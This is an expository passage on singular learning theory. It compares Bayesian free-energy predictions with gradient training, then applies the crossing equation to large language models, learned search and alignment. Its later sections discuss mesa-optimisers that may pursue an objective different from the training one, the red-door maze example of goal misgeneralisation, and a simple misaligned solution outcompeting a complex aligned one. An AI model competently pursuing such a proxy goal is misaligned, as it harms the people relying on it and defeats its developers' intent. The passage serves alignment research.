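Here α is the fraction of episodes with randomly placed cheese, and γ is the discount factor, by which the reward shrinks with every step the mouse takes. The fit explains 99% of the variation, so it can be used to test the free energy account beyond the rise in λ̂. A smaller γ increases the benefit of leaving the first policy, so the crossing should come earlier, and the transition did come earlier. A larger α also increases this benefit, as Elliott and colleagues point out, so it should bring the transition forward too if the values of λ stay the same. But in the fit, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 delays the transition by about 206 steps. Presumably, how fast gradient training builds the new policy depends on α in a way that the free energy does not capture.

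With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the networks skipped the corner-seeking policy. The Bayesian theory allows this, because a solution above the lower convex boundary of regret plotted against λ never dominates the posterior. But confirming this explanation would require accurate estimates of the differences in λ between solutions. In every run, λ̂ declined gradually during the final phase although the policy hardly changed, which supports the idea that λ̂ can fall as a network drifts within one solution.

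### A staircase without a sample size

Levine presents the missing link between geometry and gradient descent as an open mathematical problem called *Opposing staircases*, after the picture of the loss descending in steps while λ climbs. He proposes starting with deep linear networks, whose training one can solve exactly. The target splits into independent modes, each with a strength s. For two layers and suitable starting weights, the amount a of a mode that the network has learned follows

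τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. Each mode stays close to zero for a long time and then rises quickly to s. Strong modes rise first, so the loss can fall in a series of steps, with one more mode learned at each.

On each plateau the network is near a saddle point, where some directions lead downhill. The LLC is undefined there, because the volume of weights with a loss below the saddle's does not shrink to zero as the tolerance tightens. Levine suggests measuring the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and using the exponent that describes how fast this volume shrinks with ε. The problem is to find the right quantity, calculate it at every plateau, and prove or disprove that it rises as the loss falls.

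Even a proof that it rises would not show that free energy causes the steps. The training equation does not include the sample size n, because it describes gradient descent on the population loss. That corresponds to unlimited data, where the posterior would already have concentrated on the best solution.

Gradient training and the Bayesian calculation also differ in timing. With τ = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, gradient training half-learns a mode of strength 1 at time 3.5 and a mode of strength 0.5 at time 6.2, which is 1.8 times as long. In the Bayesian calculation, learning a mode of strength s lowers the loss by s²/2, so halving s multiplies the critical value of n/log n by four if both modes add equally to λ and the constant terms are equal. Lowering the starting value from one thousandth to one millionth doubles the time needed to half-learn the stronger mode but doesn't change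 the posterior.

Murfet told Filan that in deep linear networks the posterior moves through solutions of increasing complexity, as training does. If so, the two processes reach these solutions in the same order but at different times, and an experiment that records only the order cannot distinguish between them.

### Why training and the posterior can differ

The missing 6-gon is the clearest sign of a barrier, or at least of a route that training rarely finds. Murfet expects the Bayesian comparison to be more useful when a network has two possible next steps nearby than when the solutions are far apart, because the outcome for distant solutions depends on the whole course of training. The transformers that never left the ridge regression solution may be an example of the distant case, although limited capacity could also explain their behaviour.

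Where training ends can depend on where it began, whereas the posterior depends only on the data, the model and the prior. In modular addition, networks that began with the general solution largely kept it when trained on about half as many questions as a randomly initialised network needed to find it. Filan points out that deep linear networks with small starting weights move from saddle to saddle, whereas those with large ones start close to an optimum and skip these stages. Murfet speculates that the constant term could account for this, with the distribution of starting weights acting as the prior. That might explain an average over many starts, but not why two starts on the same data end in different solutions.

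The learning rate η sets the temperature and also limits where training can settle. Gradient descent cannot stay at a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η in some direction, even if the region around that minimum has the lowest free energy. In Tian's modular addition experiments, the learning rate affected whether the network found the general solution. The length of the warm-up made a difference in the regression experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues.

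The calculation can, however, include weight decay as a prior that tightens as n grows. If the prior is fixed instead, it predicts the wrong crossing for a network trained with weight decay. In the modular addition experiments, weight norm also seemed to matter more than λ.

Training that stops too early can look like a preference for the simpler solution. In the gridworld run that Elliott and colleagues use as their main example, stopping at checkpoint 2,000 would have produced an agent that heads for the corner. They note that an agent may be suboptimal because optimisation is unfinished or because a simpler policy has the lower free energy at that sample size. A long plateau is not enough to tell which explanation is right, since one of the modular addition networks generalised fully only after ten million passes through the data.

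### Checking an observed transition

A fall in loss with a rise in λ̂ resembles the Bayesian prediction but is weak evidence for it. Support for the free energy account requires the solution at the end of training to change near a calculated sample size, whatever the optimiser's settings.

1. Identify both solutions by what they compute, using inputs on which they give different answers. A jump in λ̂ alone does not show which solutions are involved.
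2. Measure both losses, and estimate both values of λ with the same sampler settings. If the loss falls and λ rises, a crossing is possible. If both fall, it requires a constant term that favours the earlier solution. If the losses are equal and λ falls, use the equal-loss formula.
3. Calculate the critical sample size and its error before looking at the training results. If the error range covers every sample size in the experiment, the result cannot count for or against the theory.
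4. Train on datasets below and above that size, drawn from the same distribution and with the same number of distinct tasks. Continue until the solutions stop changing, and compare the endpoints. A change during a single run on fixed data shows only an effect of training steps.
5. At each sample size, start some runs from one solution and some from the other. If each run keeps the solution it started with, a barrier is hiding the comparison, and sampling methods that can cross it have to establish which solution has more posterior mass.
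6. Keep the data and the prior fixed while changing the learning rate, batch size, warm-up and scale of the starting weights. If the sample size at which the endpoint changes moves with these settings, training dynamics are at least part of the cause.
7. Change the difference in loss, for instance by making the cases that only one solution handles more common. The crossing should move by the amount that the equation gives. In the gridworld, even the direction was wrong for one of the two settings.

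## Applying the calculation to large language models and learned search

A large language model learns by predicting each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the text before it. The crossing equation shows roughly how much a mechanism must improve these predictions to make up for its larger λ. The numbers below are calculated from assumed values, since nobody knows how much individual mechanisms add to λ in such a model.

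### Pretraining numbers in the formula

If a model is trained on 10¹³ tokens and each counts as an independent example, log n is 29.9. A mechanism that adds a million to λ therefore adds about 30 million nats to the free energy. To offset this, it must lower the loss by an average of 3 × 10⁻⁶ nats per token. If it helps with only one token in a million, it must save 3 nats on each of those, which means making the right token 20 times as probable.

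| Added λ | Added free energy (nats) | Required gain per token (nats) | Required gain per use, with one use per million tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000015 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.003 |
| 1 million | 30 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 |
| 1 billion | 30 billion | 0.003 | 3,000 |

No mechanism can reduce the loss on a token by 3,000 nats, so one that adds a billion to λ has to improve predictions on a much larger share of the text.

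A stored fact might add 5 to λ and save 8 nats per use, for instance by raising the probability of a name from 1 in 3,000 to near certainty. Only the uses of a fact provide data for learning it, so, as with the rare cases in the power-law example, the penalty is 5 times the logarithm of the number of uses, plus a constant term. Two uses make up for the penalty if the constant term is 10 nats, and eight if it is 50 nats. Using the logarithm of all 10¹³ tokens instead would wrongly give a penalty of 150 nats, which would take nineteen uses to make up for.

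For single mechanisms, then, degeneracy matters mainly when the competing solutions have nearly equal loss. Differences in degeneracy across the whole network could matter more. A model with 10¹¹ weights has a λ of at most 5 × 10¹⁰, which is equivalent to a loss difference of 0.15 nats per token.

Even when two solutions have equal loss, chance differences in fit can outweigh a difference in λ. If the difference between their log-probabilities has a standard deviation of 0.01 nats per token, the total difference over 10¹³ tokens has a standard deviation of about 32,000 nats, equivalent to a difference of 1,060 in λ.

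### What weakens the numbers

Tokens in the same document are not independent. If we count documents of 1,000 tokens as the examples, n falls to 10¹⁰, but the loss per example becomes the sum over 1,000 tokens, so the total loss stays the same. Only log n changes, from 29.9 to 23.0, which lowers the required gain for a million units of λ from 3 to 2.3 millionths of a nat per token. Copied text is a bigger problem, because the formula counts every copy as new evidence.

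Gradient training may also never reach the solution with the lowest free energy, just as it never reached the 6-gon.

The values of λ are more uncertain still. Besides the estimates for the Pythia models, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) cites work on a reward model with 9 billion weights. Ji, Wang and Sun warn that the usual sampler moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions, so the samples no longer describe the neighbourhood of the trained solution. But a pull towards the trained weights strong enough to preserve the predictions leaves samples that reflect only the prior.

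Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to a region where Pythia-1B's predictions stay intact. They measured the geometry of all 144 of its attention heads and MLPs (the blocks of neurons that follow attention) at 154 points in training, and compared it with a bracket-matching circuit they identified separately. Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its effect on the output (median partial rank correlation 0.51), although much of this was a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, did not follow the growth of circuit components that had already formed. Levine mentions that researchers have used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter model, but the crossing equation requires the difference in λ between two complete solutions.

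Existing estimates are also too coarse for this calculation. A sampler with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1 treats directions with curvature far below 0.001 as free, but with 10¹³ examples the posterior constrains directions with curvature down to about 10⁻¹³. A λ̂ from such a sampler could therefore be far too low to use with log n = 30.

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob agrees that the formula is exact in the limit, but objects more broadly that its error at finite n can be very large in high-dimensional networks, perhaps exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. Murfet told Filan that it is unclear whether the theory's phases and phase transitions matter for very large models, partly because nobody knows the lower-order terms. The figures for a million units and for 19 uses are therefore rough guides to scale at best.

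### The compression argument for learned search

Such a calculation could help answer an old question in AI alignment (making AI systems try to do what people intend), which is whether training produces a general-purpose search process or a collection of heuristics. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A trained network that does this is a "mesa-optimiser". Its objective may differ from the one used in training, and it could pursue the wrong objective competently in new situations.

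Hubinger and colleagues' argument from compression assumes that training favours simple solutions. A task may require a complicated policy, but a network need not store that policy if it can find good actions by searching. In their example of a single long maze, a list of every turn is long, while a program that solves any maze is fairly short. A training process that minimises description length might therefore produce a general maze solver from just one maze.

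They also offer a toy model of task diversity. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend. It spends f(x) of them on a search process that supplies x bits in any situation, and divides the rest among heuristics for the N situations. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training chooses x to maximise this total. Hubinger and colleagues leave f open. If f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, for illustration, search supplies 0.5% of the total when N is 10, 40% when N is 100, and all of it when N is 1,000.

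Two of their considerations count against learned search. Search takes computing time, so a limit on time favours heuristics worked out during training. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, but a search process may be useless until much of it is in place.

### What the free energy adds

The free energy uses λ instead of description length and also includes the loss. To displace a set of heuristics, a search mechanism must either lower the training loss or replace enough heuristics that its λ is smaller than their combined λ. Suppose search adds a million to λ and each heuristic adds 5. If the loss and constant terms are equal, search must replace more than 200,000 heuristics. If it replaces only 100,000, it must lower the loss by 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ nats per token.

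In the maze example, the solver and the stored list of turns are both perfect on the one training maze, so the solver has no loss advantage. If each stored turn adds 1 to λ and the solver adds 10,000, the list has the smaller λ for any maze with fewer than 10,000 turns. The solver's ability to handle other mazes does not affect its free energy, because those mazes are not in the training data. Training on more varied mazes would favour the solver, because the list would have to be longer.

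Search rarely replaces every heuristic. Hubinger and colleagues describe good play in chess and Go as tree search guided by heuristics, and a network that plays this way still needs to model the game and evaluate positions. But a network that already has these parts for other purposes needs to add only the search. They also suggest that predicting human behaviour may require reasoning about how people optimise, and that a network could reuse this machinery for its own search. This reuse would reduce the λ that search adds.

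Computation time affects the free energy only through its effect on the loss. A transformer computes each token with a fixed number of layers, so a search that needs more steps than those layers allow has a higher loss. Writing out intermediate steps relaxes this limit.

### Rules and algorithms in language-model arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test because exact algorithms exist. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion weights), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J answer questions such as 226 − 68. They replaced parts of a model's internal activity with activity from a different question and measured how the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce the right answers.

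Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the questions that type responds to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics".

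In Pythia, these rules accumulated gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, with no sign of a different mechanism before them. This fits a Bayesian account in which each specialised mechanism becomes favoured at its own sample size, but it also fits many other theories, and nobody estimated λ for the rules.

The amount of pretraining data makes it surprising that such rules persist. Suppose an exact algorithm adds 10,000 more to λ than the rules do, and one token in 100,000 is the answer to a calculation. At 10¹³ tokens, the algorithm has the lower free energy if it reduces the average loss on those answer tokens by 0.003 nats. If a model trained on that much text still relies on inexact rules, the difference in λ may be much larger than 10,000, or gradient descent may have trouble finding the algorithm.

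The line between rules and algorithms is also blurred. Suppose one neuron indicates that the answer lies between 150 and 159, a second that it is even, and a third that it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158 satisfies all three. A complete set of such crude rules would be an exact method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Nikankin and colleagues as evidence that language models combine operations with several moduli, and describes circuits in these models as general, reusable algorithms.

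Other studies find more organisation than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies a separate group of neurons for each digit of the answer, and intervening on one group selectively changes its digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a division in the field between heuristic accounts and an algorithmic one, in which mid-sized models add numbers with a version of the "clock" method. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their result may depend on how a model tokenises numbers. Their models treat a number such as 226 as one token, which makes digit-by-digit methods harder to learn.

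A general mechanism should also serve several kinds of task, since reuse keeps its λ from growing with each new one. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) looked for such reuse in five models and found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic. Even the circuits for analysing the structure of sentences and of arithmetic expressions, two problems that seem similar, transferred poorly to each other. Within arithmetic, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examined whether the same neurons handle symbols, word problems and code. It copied the activity of shared neurons from a format where the model succeeds to one where it fails, to test whether the failure comes from a different circuit or from the wrong activity in the same one.

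### Evidence of planning

Search requires a model to consider future outcomes, and researchers have found some planning inside language models. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it" and found that it represented the rhyme "rabbit" in advance and built the next line towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on the same task and found that it improvised a rhyme without any detectable plan.

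Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two requirements for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. The model with 14 billion weights was usually right, while the two smallest always chose "a". Strengthening the features for the planned word improved the choice of "an" even in models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so these had the beginnings of the same mechanism. On rhyming couplets, the larger models often picked a rhyme early but seldom chose the earlier words in the line to lead up to it.

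Planning one word ahead is still far from search, which has to compare alternatives by some standard. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to search, finding that models retain information about correct continuations they do not use. However, the models' predictions depend mostly on recent computations, and how far ahead they plan varies with the task. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cites mechanistic evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, where looking ahead directly improves the moves.

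These studies found evidence of specialised rules, structured arithmetic and limited planning, but none shows a single search process that serves many tasks. The Qwen and Gemma models have at most 14 billion weights, and planning in the Qwen models improved with size, so larger models could differ. The experiments also examine computation inside the network, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can list and compare alternatives in text, which requires much less search within a single pass.

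### Equal loss and different goals

Even if a network learns to search, the training loss may not determine what it searches for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things behave identically in training, and behave differently only when the doors are blue and something else is red.

If the two agents have equal losses and behave identically in training, their free energies differ by Δλ log n + Δc. At n = 10¹³, a difference of one unit in λ changes the posterior odds by a factor of 10¹³, unless a difference in the constant terms offsets it. The posterior could therefore favour one goal overwhelmingly, but nobody has measured the sign of Δλ or Δc for two goals in a language model, so we cannot yet use the theory to predict which goal.

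Training examples that separate the goals can change the outcome. If 1,000 examples contain blue doors and the red-seeking agent loses 1 nat on each, its total disadvantage of 1,000 nats offsets a λ advantage of 33. If seeking doors added 10,000 to λ, about 300,000 such examples would be needed to offset the increase.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control this kind of choice in small transformers that classify strings of brackets. One solution checks that the brackets nest correctly, and the other only checks that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both fit the training data perfectly. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affects the λ of each solution, then changed the data to raise the λ of the unwanted solution. Retraining on the new data changed the proportion of networks that learned each solution.

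This shows that the data can affect which of two perfect solutions is chosen, but it is weaker evidence about λ itself. If both solutions fit every example exactly, changing the frequencies of existing examples, without removing any, multiplies the excess loss by a factor between two positive constants. The true λ therefore stays the same, by a rule Lin proves. The new frequencies can still affect the constant term, λ̂ at the sampler's temperature, or how fast gradient descent learns each solution. Wang and Murfet also state that their reasoning assumes gradient training finds the solutions the posterior favours.

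### A simple misaligned solution and a complex aligned one

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the crossing equation to alignment by comparing a simple but misaligned solution with a complex but aligned one. Even if the aligned solution has the lowest loss of all, the posterior puts more weight on the misaligned one below the critical sample size. Perfectly specified training data would therefore not guarantee the intended behaviour at a finite sample size. If the aligned solution's λ is higher by a million and its loss is lower by 10⁻⁶ nats per token, it overtakes the misaligned one at about 31 trillion tokens.

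We expect such a difference in λ because human values involve many rules, exceptions and fine distinctions. A model might learn a shortcut that satisfies thousands of pages of specifications on most training inputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore argue that developers need to understand how training data shapes a model's internal structure.

The argument is more worrying for alignment training than for pretraining, because alignment datasets are much smaller. With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so a solution that adds 1,000 to λ must lower the loss by 0.014 nats per example. With 10¹³ examples, it must lower the loss by only 3 × 10⁻⁹ nats per example. However, alignment training starts from a pretrained model rather than a broad prior. That model may already contain most of what the aligned solution needs, in which case the solution's extra λ could be small.

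The equation also does not show that the aligned solution is the more complex one. In the regression experiments that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite as support, the simpler solution was ridge regression, which handles new tasks better. The same preference for simplicity can favour either a solution people want or one they don't want.

Reinforcement learning complicates this further because the model's actions affect which data it sees next, so the examples are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. The free energy formula of Elliott and colleagues covers such data, but not gradient-based training.

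### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Hubinger, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A large network can fit random labels, so it can also represent many functions that fit the real training data but fail on new examples. Networks must therefore have some bias towards simple functions. The theory shows a bias towards small λ, but whether a simple function has a small λ depends on how the weights encode functions.

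His example is a model with 15 weights that represents polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The only data point is x = 1, y = 1. Skalse claims that f(x) = x⁴ has the smallest λ because more weights can then vary freely, even though the constant function f(x) = 1 seems the simplest fit.

The example does not quite work as he describes it. With one data point, λ is 1/2 at every exact fit, since changing θ₁ always changes the prediction at x = 1. If the data come from one of these functions at five or more different inputs, an exact fit requires every coefficient to be right. Each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ whether its true value is 1 or 0, because a squared product of weights also has λ = 1/2. So λ is 5/2 for both functions, and they differ only in the multiplicity m, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. This gives x⁴ an advantage of 4 log log n,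 or 7.7 nats at a thousand examples.

Replacing each product with a power of a single weight fixes the example. The coefficients are then θ₁, θ₂², θ₃³, θ₄⁴ and θ₅⁵, and λ is 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant. In his reply, Murfet was unsure which function had the smaller λ in the original example but accepted that examples of this kind exist.

Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than it seems to need can generalise at all, apart from doubts about large-n limits and the difference between gradient training and Bayesian learning. But he agrees with Skalse that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data, although it reduces that problem to explaining why λ is small for these networks and data. He also accepts that some introductions to the theory gave readers the wrong impression.

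Other replies defend a practical link between λ and simplicity. Carroll calls the polynomial example pathological and expects λ to correlate with program length in real networks. Skalse expects this too, but notes that it is an extra assumption. Another commenter points out that if a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four has a spare unit and therefore extra degeneracy. This links small λ to functions that small networks can represent, but the link helps only if real data resemble such functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues more generally that no method can learn from limited data without some bias, so a theory of generalisation has to justify a particular bias.

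Some of Skalse's objections go too far. λ depends on how weights map to functions, as Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam replied to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores this map. For a Bayesian learner, the expected excess loss of about λ/n is also a real result about generalisation. Skalse instead attributes generalisation to a map biased towards simple functions. One commenter points out that any simple map gives complex functions a low average prior probability, so this bias alone cannot explain why neural networks do better than polynomials.

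His central criticism still holds, and it applies directly to learned search. A short program for search does not imply a small λ in a transformer, so the compression argument depends on a measurement that nobody has made. The λ/n result also does not help with the agent in the maze, because it concerns new mazes like those in training, where all doors are red and the two possible agents make the same moves.
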